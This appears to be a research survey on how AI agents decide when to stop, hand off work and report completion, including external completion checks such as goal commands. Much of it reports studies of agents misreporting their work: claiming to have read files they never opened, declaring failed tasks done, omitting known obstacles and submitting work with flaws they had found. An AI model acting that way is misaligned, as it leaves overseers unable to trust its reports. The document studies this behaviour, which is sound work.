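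Easier handoffs also led some agents to give up too soon. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed back a task with a temporary fault and no repair, although the fault would have cleared if the agent had kept trying. Ten is small compared with the hundreds of runs that no longer went to the limit, but a firm whose systems often fail briefly would see more of these mistakes. How readily an agent should hand work back also depends on how long a person takes to respond. A needless handoff might delay the work by ten minutes at noon, or until morning if it happens at midnight.

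### What the handoffs leave out

A person who receives a handoff needs to know what the agent has already done, what blocked it, what help it needs and when the work can resume. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra grade 3,149 handoffs from runs with persistent barriers, without showing it which model had written each one. It graded 74.1% as giving the recipient enough information to act and the rest as needing clarification.

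Nearly all the handoffs fully described the blocker, the help needed and the condition for resuming. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress, such as which changes it had saved, what remained to be done and whether it had tested anything. Models that submitted handoffs more often didn't necessarily write better ones. Kimi K2.5 submitted a handoff in 82.0% of runs, but only 52.7% of its handoffs contained enough information. Qwen3-Coder-30B submitted one in only 19.7% of runs, but 86.9% of its handoffs contained enough information.

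Finding the details missing from a handoff can take longer than removing the blocker. If the retailer's agent reports only that it needs access to the sales database, an administrator can grant it in a minute, but a data scientist who takes over the job still has to find out whether the agent has already removed duplicate customers and whether anybody has checked the result. Chen and colleagues recommend that the handoff form include fields for saved changes, unfinished work and the state of testing. That would make omissions less likely but wouldn't ensure that the entries are accurate. The grader saw only the task and the handoff, so it could judge whether an account of the agent's progress was complete but not whether it was accurate.

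## Recognising that a task is finished

In most jobs, an agent has to decide for itself that the work is complete or that doing more wouldn't be worthwhile. These reasons to stop are less clear than an obstacle such as being unable to log in to a database.

There are three good reasons to stop: the work already meets its requirements, nothing the agent can do will meet them, or more work isn't worth the effort. The agent should report which one applies. The retailer's agent might report that its study of repeat orders is complete, that it can't answer the question from the sales records, or that it has skipped two minor checks to save time. If it reports only that it has stopped, the data scientist has to work out why.

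### A rule for stopping

In all three cases, the agent should continue as long as the expected gain from another step outweighs the time and resources that step would take. If the study is complete, another step gains nothing. If the records can't answer the question, no step can help. If only minor checks remain, each may help a little, but not enough to justify the effort. Some steps have no value alone. For example, downloading last year's orders improves the study only after the agent has analysed them. In those cases, the agent should weigh the expected gain from the whole remaining plan against the time and resources it would take.

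The agent can usually find out how much computing a step will use, but it has to guess how likely the step is to help, how much an improvement matters to the person waiting, and how much a delay would bother them. It has some evidence about whether the work meets the requirements, such as a test result, but the requirements may include things nobody wrote down.

Near the end of a job, the main uncertainty is whether the work is already finished. Let q be the chance that it is, L the time somebody will lose if the agent hands over unfinished work, and c the time that another check would take. If the check would reveal any gap, it is worth making when

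(1 − q) × L > c

Suppose an unfinished report would waste 90 minutes of the data scientist's time and a check takes five. The agent should then check unless it is at least 94% sure that the report is complete. An agent that is 97% sure will stop without checking. If its reports are complete only 80% of the time when it gives that estimate, skipping the check saves five minutes but wastes an average of 18. An agent that is 80% sure when the true figure is 99% spends five minutes on a check that saves less than one on average. Overconfidence therefore leads to premature termination, which means stopping before the work meets its requirements, while underconfidence leads to over-persistence, in this case carrying on after the work is finished.

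### What ends an agent's loop

Most agent frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agents, let the model decide when a task is finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined what makes a run stop in 17 widely used frameworks. In normal use, 13 stop on a signal from the model and three on a rule in the surrounding software. The documentation for the other, CrewAI, doesn't explain how a normal run ends.

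| What ends the loop | Examples | What it reveals about the work |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes no further tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK | The model wrote only text, which could be an answer, a question or a comment |
| The model uses a "done" action or writes an agreed phrase | smolagents, Google ADK, CAMEL | The model treated the task as finished |
| The run reaches a limit on steps or spending | Semantic Kernel, after five rounds by default | Nothing, except that the budget is gone |
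| A rule outside the model applies | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify | Whatever the rule tests |

Many frameworks combine these. Vercel's AI SDK, for example, stops when the model makes no tool call, or after 20 steps by default. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover a range of designs rather than at random, so the figure of 13 out of 17 can't be generalised to all agent software.

Codex's basic loop stops when the model makes no tool call. This rule is simple, but it means that any plain message ends the run. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that started a long forecasting job in the background, wrote that it would check the results when they were ready, and asked what the user would like to focus on next. No user was there to answer, and the message ended the run. The surrounding software killed the job, and the agent produced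 no result. Software can also record such a run wrongly. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, marks a run as "finished" when the model replies without a tool call. Its code defines "finished" as having completed the task, although it has a separate status for stuck runs.

### Progress reports during customer service

If a signal from the model ends the loop, the result depends on whether the model tracks its progress accurately. Wang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, in which an agent uses tools to solve problems for a simulated customer. They added one instruction telling the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag giving the stage of the task (gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed). A program determined the true stage without using the tag, by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulated system. Before the agent had changed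 anything, the program accepted either of the first two tags, because the system's state is the same in both stages.

The main results cover 11 models, each of which attempted all 114 telecom tasks. Seven models tagged at least 93% of the messages that needed a tag, and the other four tagged about 10% or fewer. The table shows how often five of those seven gave the correct stage.

| Model | Before acting | Partly done | Completed |
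|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

In the middle of a task, the older OpenAI models were nearly always wrong about whether it was finished, though they were usually right at the end. GPT-6 Astra was always right in the middle, but it reported finished work as unfinished slightly more than half the time. Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern less strongly and was right 94.7% of the time in the middle and 63.6% at the end. Its figures cover 106 of its 114 tasks, because the model playing the customer changed after the first eight.

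The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra exclude the effect of a formatting problem. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a data format, and the original scoring program couldn't find the tags inside, so it gave the model zero at every stage. A framework that searched for the tag as strictly would have received no usable reports from GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model mid-task in the test.

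Most of the mid-task errors understated progress. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage before the agent had acted, and the rest were for a completed task. For GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the errors were concentrated in tasks with several faults to repair. A model that has fixed one fault and is about to fix another might reasonably describe itself as "ready to act", so some of these errors may come from the definitions of the tags. A premature claim of completion is harder to justify and would do more damage, since it could end the job.

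The newest models' errors at the end all went the other way, and some may reflect reasonable caution. Twenty of the tasks required the agent to transfer the customer to a human, and the benchmark counted them as complete after the transfer. GPT-6 Astra had 18 opportunities to report such a task as completed and never did, perhaps because the customer still had the problem. It also never reported completion in 42 other cases where the system was in the right state but the customer hadn't yet written anything like "it works now". It was right in 65 of the remaining 75 cases (87%). Wang and colleagues detected the customers' confirmations with a list of keywords, and they don't conclude that caution caused the pattern. Still, a good support worker often waits for the customer to confirm a repair, so the 48.1% partly reflects a disagreement about what "completed" means.

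The tags didn't control when these runs ended. In a separate mode of τ²-bench, the agent works without a customer and ends the run with a "done" action. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 30 of the 114 tasks in this mode, and GPT-4.1 on 63. A zero doesn't prove that the model thought it had succeeded, but in one run the agent called "done" after measuring an internet speed of 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200.

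### Reports at fixed points in a script

In τ²-bench, the conversation determines when a report is due, so Wang and colleagues built StageIF, which stops scripted tasks at chosen points and asks the model for the next message. In one example, a user wants to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The script has already moved the meeting, so the model should report that the task is partly done. It can fail by notifying the participants without reporting, leaving out the report, formatting it wrongly, or naming the wrong stage.

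The main test had 12 scenarios in scheduling and customer support, and the researchers fixed the correct answers before running any model. Each scenario had four points where a report was due and one where the model should call a tool without reporting. The table shows how often four of the seven models gave a correct report.

| Model | Waiting for the user | Ready to act | One step done | Finished |
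|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.7% | 58.2% | 34.5% | 54.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 21.7% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 97.9% |

For six of the seven models, accuracy at the end of the task was between 29 and 89 percentage points higher than the average before the end. GPT-5.5 showed no reliable difference. In most mid-task failures, the model gave no report or made a tool call instead. At most 13.6% of responses at any point gave the wrong stage. The lowest scores on StageIF therefore mainly reflect models that kept working without reporting, whereas on τ²-bench models reported the wrong stage.

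Reminders and extra information helped little. For the six models that had a gap, stating the true stage in the prompt closed at most about a sixth of it. A reminder just before the reply raised accuracy by at most 9.3 percentage points. Letting models reason before replying changed which mistakes they made more than it changed the number of mistakes.

Asking models directly what stage a task had reached helped in some cases. Three models had left out a report in some replies while waiting for information from the user. When the researchers asked about the stage separately, the models answered correctly 98% of the time. In other cases, models had wrongly reported a half-finished task as completed. When the researchers asked the same question again, all 820 replies repeated the mistake. A supervising program that asks "Are you sure you've finished?" may therefore recover a missing report but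 not correct a false one.

The models' reports of completion also changed without any change in the task's progress. In one experiment, the researchers removed the tool needed for the remaining step and told the model that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do. When several agents share a job, the software therefore needs to distinguish between one agent finishing its part and the whole job being finished.

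### How the stopping rule changes the result

Wang and colleagues then ran eight models on the scripted tasks under different stopping rules. One rule ended the session if the model's tag was "completed" or missing. Another passed control back to a simulated user whenever the model made no tool call. Under a third, a program checked the state of the task and sent the agent a message to continue if work remained. The researchers tried two versions of that message, one of which added an instruction to use default values for any missing details.

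| Stopping rule | Tasks completed | Sessions that stalled |
|---|---|---|
| The model's progress tag | 40.8% | 33.3% |
| No tool call | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| Outside program, basic message | 40.8% | 59.0% |
| Outside program, message allowing defaults | 81.1% | 18.6% |

A session stalled when the agent handed control to a user who had nothing to add. Under the strict tag rule, a further 22.7% of sessions ended because the tag was missing, but only 1.6% ended because the model claimed completion too early.

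The outside program did twice as well when its message let agents use defaults, which suggests that many agents had stopped to wait for details they didn't need. The simulated users under the first two rules also allowed defaults, so the fairest comparison is between 81.1% and the two lower figures at the top of the table. That comparison is still imperfect because the outside program also changed who told the agent to continue, and only the models under the tag rule had instructions about reporting. The experiment shows that the design of the loop can matter a lot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of taking the decision away from the model.

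### Stopping early and carrying on in research

Research tasks have less definite endings than customer service tasks. Fei and colleagues gave agents 100 research tasks based on published papers, 70 of them with no score to aim for. Eight combinations of model and software attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each. A judging agent read the full records, including code and data, and labelled each run with any of 45 types of failure it found. Its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 50 runs (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

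One run by Qwen3.7-Max ended after four turns and about 65 seconds, before the agent had run any experiment. It wrote a hypothesis and a way to disprove it, then said it was stopping and was ready for the next instruction. Such early stops seem uncommon. Premature termination, persisting with a dead end, and adjusting minor details instead of trying a different approach together made up only about 3% of the 12,712 failures the judge recorded.

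A much more common failure was to find a serious flaw and submit the work anyway, which happened in 82.5% of runs. Fei and colleagues classify this separately from premature termination, but under the stopping rule these agents also stopped too soon, because a valuable step remained. One agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs, and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. In its own review, the agent noted that the neural network was almost certainly broken, which made the result "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison with little work, but it did neither and opened its summary with the 22.4% figure.

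Another agent had the opposite trouble with part of a job. Its score was the average over six problems, and it correctly identified the one dragging the average down, which scored −12.1. After one failed attempt to improve it, the agent spent its remaining effort on a problem where it had already beaten the published result. This raised that problem's score from 0.38 to 0.79, but the average only from −2.03 to −1.96. The agent had decided that a lack of data limited the worst problem. If so, leaving it alone was sensible, but the extra work on the other problem still barely improved the average.

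All the runs had fixed limits on time and computing. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that some agents may have stopped early because they were short of resources, but they don't report how much of the budget remained. This matters because leaving a flaw uncorrected with five minutes left is a different decision from leaving it with five hours left. The judge's labels are least certain for failures of self-review and replanning, which leave fewer traces in the files than failures such as code that contradicts the report.

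### Stopping errors on ordinary computers

The best evidence from everyday use comes from eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,258 commands in 12 programs, including Word and Excel. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, completed 52.5% of them. The researchers later gave the same commands to four other models, which completed fewer.

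GPT-5 partly completed another 431 commands and made a stopping error in 17.6% of them, or about 6% of all commands. Across the five models, 19.1% of partly completed commands had a stopping error. These figures combine stopping too early, continuing without changing anything, and repeating an action, so they don't show which was most common. In one case, a user asked for a new sheet in Excel. The agent created it but didn't signal that it was done and kept adding sheets, which left the user with a file to clean up.

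Agents in the study also misjudged whether a task was possible. When a user asked for custom margins in Word, the agent failed to find the setting and reported that no such option existed. A blind user would find that claim particularly hard to check, since finding hidden settings was part of the reason to use an agent. Another agent chose the option to save a document as a PDF but never pressed the final "Save" button. The models are now old, so current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the commands came from real users with their own purposes.

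### Reaching a goal and reporting it

A low success rate can mean that an agent failed to do the work, or that it did the work and failed to notice. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two failures using 1,000 tasks in simulated homes, such as turning on a lamp. They measured how often the agent reached the goal, and how often it both reached the goal and reported it correctly. The agent saw only the view from a camera at its position, and had to end each task with a report on the outcome.

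Two models reached the goal almost equally often, Doubao-Seed-1.8 in 40.4% of tasks and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%. Doubao reached it and reported correctly in 37.1% of tasks, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it never reported, and usually kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps.

Other models reported success too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its tasks with a false report of success, and GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% with one. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of these false reports came when the agent had made no progress. These agents may have misread the scene or used the report to end the task when they were stuck.

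The researchers then told agents when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. The share of tasks in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its correctly reported successes rose by 13.0 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, false reports fell by 23 points, but tasks that ended without a report rose by 8.5 points, and correctly reported successes rose by less than one point. This help therefore didn't reliably improve agents' decisions about when to stop.

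Newer models do better on similar tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot and ended each attempt by stating whether they had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, was correct in 68 of 75 attempts. Claude Opus 5 was correct in 50 attempts with the researchers' own software and 42 in Claude Code. Both models almost always recognised success. GPT-6 Astra reported failure after one of its 55 successes, and Claude Opus 5 after one of 71 across both sets of attempts.

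The models reported their results less accurately after failing. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported 14 of its 20 failures, wrongly claimed success in three, and reached a limit before making a statement in the other three. Claude Opus 5 correctly reported only about a third of its failures. Many of the rest also ended at a limit with no statement, which shows persisting too long or working slowly more than misjudging the result.

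### One ability or several

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, treat continuing after completion, stopping too early, and repeating steps as three separate types of failure. To test a diagnostic tool, they inserted failures into successful runs, so their data can't show how often each type occurs naturally or whether the types share a cause.

In the household tasks, models that reached the goal equally often differed widely in how often they reported it, which shows that recognising the end of a job is at least partly separate from doing it. Recognition depends on how well an agent distinguishes finished from unfinished work, and on how sure it has to be before it stops. An agent that only becomes more cautious about stopping will stop too early less often but carry on too long more often, which is roughly how Claude Sonnet 4 changed when it received feedback. To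 reduce both errors, the agent has to judge the state of the work better or get better evidence about it.

An agent can also judge correctly and then fail to act on its judgment. This happened when research agents identified a serious flaw and submitted the work unchanged, and when software agents kept working after they had enough evidence of a permanent barrier. Similarly, the three models that left reports out of their StageIF messages could nearly always name the stage when asked directly. Training an agent to judge its progress more accurately wouldn't necessarily correct any of these failures, but software that rejects a report with an unresolved flaw might help.

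Performance also varies with the setting. GPT-6 Astra reported more than half of the finished telecom tasks as unfinished but hardly ever made this mistake with the robot. Claude Opus 5 recognised completion 63.6% of the time on τ²-bench and 98.8% in StageIF. A company can't safely assume that an agent that stops at the right time on one kind of work will do so on another.

### How closely the tests resemble ordinary work

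In most of these tests, a program can detect when the task is finished, for example by checking whether a lamp is on or an internet connection is fast enough. This makes the scores dependable, but the tests leave out jobs where people disagree about what counts as finished or decide only after seeing a draft. GPT-6 Astra's low score for completed telecom tasks may come partly from such a disagreement, even in a simulation with fixed rules.

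The tests also provide little evidence about when more work stops being worthwhile. They limit the number of steps or the amount of computing, but an agent usually gains nothing by finishing under the limit, and nobody is waiting for the result. An agent that makes ten unnecessary checks can get the same score as one that makes none. At the retailer, those checks might delay a decision by a day. Researchers could measure this by penalising agents for each step and rewarding them for the value of the result, or by asking people who commissioned real work when they would have preferred the agent to stop.

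The three-week study of blind users is the closest to ordinary work, but most of its commands were short and its models are old. The tests of newer models use simulated customers, scripted conversations or a robot in a single fixed scene for each task. None of these studies tests a current agent on a week-long project for a real client, where a mistaken decision to stop or continue could do the most harm.

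## Reports of finished work that is not finished

The person who gave an agent a job usually reads its final report first, and may read nothing else before accepting the work. An agent that stops too early can still be useful if it reports what is missing. Suppose the retailer's agent has to read 1,000 comments from customers who left, and stops after 600. If the agent reports this, the data scientist can accept the sample or send it back for the rest, but won't know there is a choice to make if the agent reports that it read all 1,000.

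An agent overclaims when it reports more completed work than it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that overclaiming can mislead other agents as well as people. When a job takes several sessions, an agent that resumes it works from the earlier agent's record of what is done, so a false claim that gets past the first reader may never be checked again. In a long chain of AI steps with a single check at the end, a false report also makes that check more likely to miss errors.

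### Claims about files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured overclaiming with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks that agents could complete. In each task, the agent reviews a collection of files, writes a one-page brief and explains how it scoped the review. The researchers planted defects in the files to see what a partial review would miss.

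| Task | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit a billing service's security | 100 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
| Review a company's cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4 | A function checks permission for only the first account in a batch |
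| Check mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Plan a software team's next round of work | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

A program counted a file as opened if the output of the agent's tools included a line that appears in no other file of the collection. This rule is generous, since an agent gets credit for a whole file after seeing one line of it. Files opened by a subagent (a helper the main agent starts) also counted. An AI judge then compared the agent's brief and closing message with the list of opened and unopened files. When the researchers repeated each judgment eight times, all eight agreed in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a complete review or only failed to mention the files it hadn't opened.

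In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models, the agent left at least one file unopened. The agent explicitly claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the unopened files in 27.5%, and disclosed them in only 19.6%. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews: claimed completeness | Incomplete reviews: left out the gap | Incomplete reviews: admitted the gap |
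|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks only) | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

Grok 4.6 looks far more honest than the other models if only false statements count, but if omissions count too, it misled the reader about three-quarters of the time. Omissions can be hard to spot. In one release check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents.

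The false claims were often specific. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but wrote that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in a release check, described its review as "not a sample", and missed a defect in one of the 46 files it skipped. But on the proof task, another run of Claude Opus 5 listed how many proofs it had read in each folder and called the 113 unread ones in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

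Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about how much an agent has read from its claim of completeness. The comparison pools different models and tasks, so it doesn't show whether reading more would change a particular agent's honesty.

Agents that falsely claimed their review was complete missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap at least let readers know the review was incomplete, but they missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hardest to find.

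Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models with subagents either required or forbidden. Requiring them raised the average share of files opened from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with false claims or omissions rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so misleading reports fell from 46% to 31% of all runs. A firm that wants its staff to receive fewer misleading reports would be better off requiring subagents for this kind of work.

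These rates shouldn't be applied to other work. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably lead agents to overclaim. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made Anthropic's models look worse. All the models tested are at least one version behind the newest.

### What misreports cost developers

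Developers often run into the same problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions from records that developers had made public between September 2024 and April 2026. An AI model searched the sessions for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass removed cases that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these to be genuine.

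In 22.6% of the episodes (about 3,600), the agent misreported its own work, for example by saying a deployment had succeeded when the developer then found it had failed. The only more common problems were ignoring an explicit instruction (38.3%) and misreading what the developer wanted (27.0%). In over a quarter of the misreports, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, often while claiming to have followed it.

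Misreports grew as a share of all episodes over the period, while the number of episodes per user message fell. Other problems declined faster than misreports, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. Tang and colleagues compared code editors with the command line, and the rise in share was not statistically reliable within either setting. Misreports were more common on the command line, where people tend to delegate larger tasks, so some of the rise may reflect developers moving there.

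Across all types of episode, 90.5% did no harm beyond wasting the developer's effort and reducing their trust. Another 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. Developers prevented much of the harm themselves. When the conversation showed a problem being fixed, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in only 3% of cases. The study can't count misreports that nobody noticed, which may be the most harmful kind.

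Yang and colleagues looked more closely at the misreports that Tang and colleagues had collected from SWE-chat, a set of command-line sessions that was one of their two sources. They kept the 395 claims that the agent corrected, or admitted were wrong, after the user challenged them. For 339 of these, they could tell from the records what had gone wrong.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
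| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", after the agent changed one form but not the other controls on the page |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 pending items, when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio, presented as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A new version is running and healthy, based on a check of the old version |

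The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

In one case of overstated success, an agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposal to add changes to a software project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user then noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent uploaded the work again under the branch name it expected, but the pull request didn't change. It eventually found that the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy of the project, while the agent had been uploading to the main copy. It uploaded the merged work to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request was ready to merge. A reviewer who checked only the tests and the first upload would have found nothing wrong, because the agent had done both.

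Dealing with a misreport took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the averages. The time excludes gaps before the user's messages, when they may have been reading or testing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages during these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that difference probably comes from the broken software rather than the false report about it.

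To estimate how common misreports are, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 work reports against the agents' records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of them, and three or more in 13.1%. A wrong file count is enough to put a report in the first group, so 37.2% is not the share of jobs that failed. It may be too low as a rate of misreports, because the researchers didn't count claims they couldn't confirm or refute from the records.

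All of these sessions come from developers who publish their logs, and the 339 classified claims come from misreports that a user caught. Anyone who runs the program can see that a repair failed, but running it won't show that the agent never opened a file. Collections based on complaints will therefore contain too few claims like those in OverclaimBench.

### Obstacles missing from GPT-6.2's reports

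An agent can also mislead by leaving out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) disclosed that in two tests the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and the card's summary describes the missing items as "known obstacles" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

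OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Developers who run the models in other software may need to write similar instructions. The reduction shows that the models can often report an obstacle when instructed to, so inability can't explain all of the omissions.

### Why agents overclaim

Training may reward agents for looking finished. A person or program grades a model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what earned high grades. A grader who sees only the final report can't distinguish a complete review from a false claim of one, and may even give the false claim a higher grade than an honest admission that the review is incomplete. Smyth and colleagues add that the same problem could arise even with a grader that makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are so short that agents always finish them, doing the work and claiming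 to have done it earn the same grades. The difference appears only later, on long tasks where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it.

This explanation has some direct support. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported that it reduced these claims by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. But the three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Perhaps learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a tedious one. Tang and colleagues also suspect the rewards, but neither they nor Smyth and colleagues tested whether training causes overclaiming.

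Another possibility is that agents misjudge the state of their work. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and told the user that this "ensures tables exist", but the same errors came back when the user restarted the server. The routine was discarding every command because each block began with a comment. In 16.5% of the classified claims, agents similarly treated an edit or a limited test as proof that something worked.

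An agent can also misjudge a file it has read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to check, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and approved it. In those runs it also claimed that every step had a justification, although only the faulty step had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected.

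Without guidance, even a strong model can overlook false claims when it has the records to check them. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, and it flagged 60% of them. When it followed a procedure based on their categories, it flagged 87%, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The evidence was therefore usually available before the agent wrote its report.

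Misjudgment is a poor explanation for the most extreme claims in OverclaimBench. An agent that loses count might overlook five of 240 files, but it should seldom overlook 239. False claims also didn't become rarer as the number of skipped files grew, as they should have if miscounting were the main cause.

Unclear requirements could explain some of the omissions. An agent asked to review a payments service might reasonably search for risky code without opening every file, and nobody may have told it to list what it left out. The effect of the added instructions in Codex fits this explanation. Unclear requirements don't explain a claim to have read 240 files in full, which is false however the task is interpreted. In the coding sessions, Tang and colleagues' AI judge could not determine from the logs what caused 48% of the misreports.

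The three explanations probably apply to different cases. Unclear requirements fit omissions best, and misjudgment fits repairs that the agent never tested properly. Rewards for work that looks finished are the most plausible explanation for detailed claims about files the agent never opened, mainly because the other two explanations fit those claims poorly.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

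Researchers could stop an agent partway through a file review, copy the session several times, and change one thing in each copy before the agent writes its report. Every copy would contain the same work, so any difference in the reports would come from the change.

| Change to the copy | If training rewards looking finished | If the agent misjudges its work | If the requirements are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
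| Ask only which files are still unopened | Correct answer, although other copies claim completeness | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
| Add an accurate list of unopened files | False claims continue | False claims mostly stop | Omissions may continue |
| Define "reviewed" and require a list of unopened files | Some false claims continue | False claims continue | Omissions mostly stop |

Asking the agent directly about the gap would be the most informative, but a correct answer wouldn't prove that the agent had been hiding it, because the agent might check its records only when asked. The answer may also depend on the kind of error. When models were asked about their stage in a scripted task, they supplied missing reports but repeated false ones.

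Yang and colleagues suggest comparing an overstated report, a faithful one and one with too many caveats, all describing the same work. To test whether training creates pressure to overclaim, researchers could give all three to the graders that companies use in training. If the overstated report earns the highest grade, the pressure exists. The test needs the report with too many caveats because a grader that punishes only false claims would teach agents to say as little as possible.

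The second step is to train two copies of a model on the same long tasks. Graders would see only the final report from the first copy, but would compare the second copy's report with the full record of its work. If the second copy overclaims less, the researchers should also ask both copies which files they left unopened. If both answer equally accurately, that would suggest the training changed what the model reports. If the second copy answers more accurately, that would suggest it learned to keep track of its work. Researchers could run this experiment without an AI company's cooperation, because anyone can download and retrain Qwen3.8-27B, which falsely claimed completeness in 73.7% of its incomplete reviews.

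## Completion checks outside the agent

One remedy for agents that stop early or overclaim is to have something else decide when the work is finished. A person writes down what must be true at the end, and the agent works until it proposes to stop. A completion check that doesn't rely on the agent's own statement then either accepts the proposal or sends the agent back to work. At the retailer, a program could count how many of the 1,000 customer comments have a label in the results, and send the agent back if only 600 do.

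### Goal commands in coding tools

Several coding tools now have a command, usually typed as /goal, that keeps an agent working over many turns. In Claude Code, a user can set the goal "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean", where linting is an automatic search for common mistakes in code. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation after each turn and decides whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible. If it isn't met yet, Claude starts another turn with the model's reason as guidance. Otherwise, the goal ends.

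The judging model can't run commands or open files, so it relies only on the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to name one measurable end state, how Claude should prove it, and anything that mustn't change along the way. This works well when Claude runs the tests and their output appears in the conversation. If Claude merely writes that it has read every file, the judging model can't verify that. For a firmer check, users can write a Stop hook, which can run their own script whenever Claude finishes a turn.

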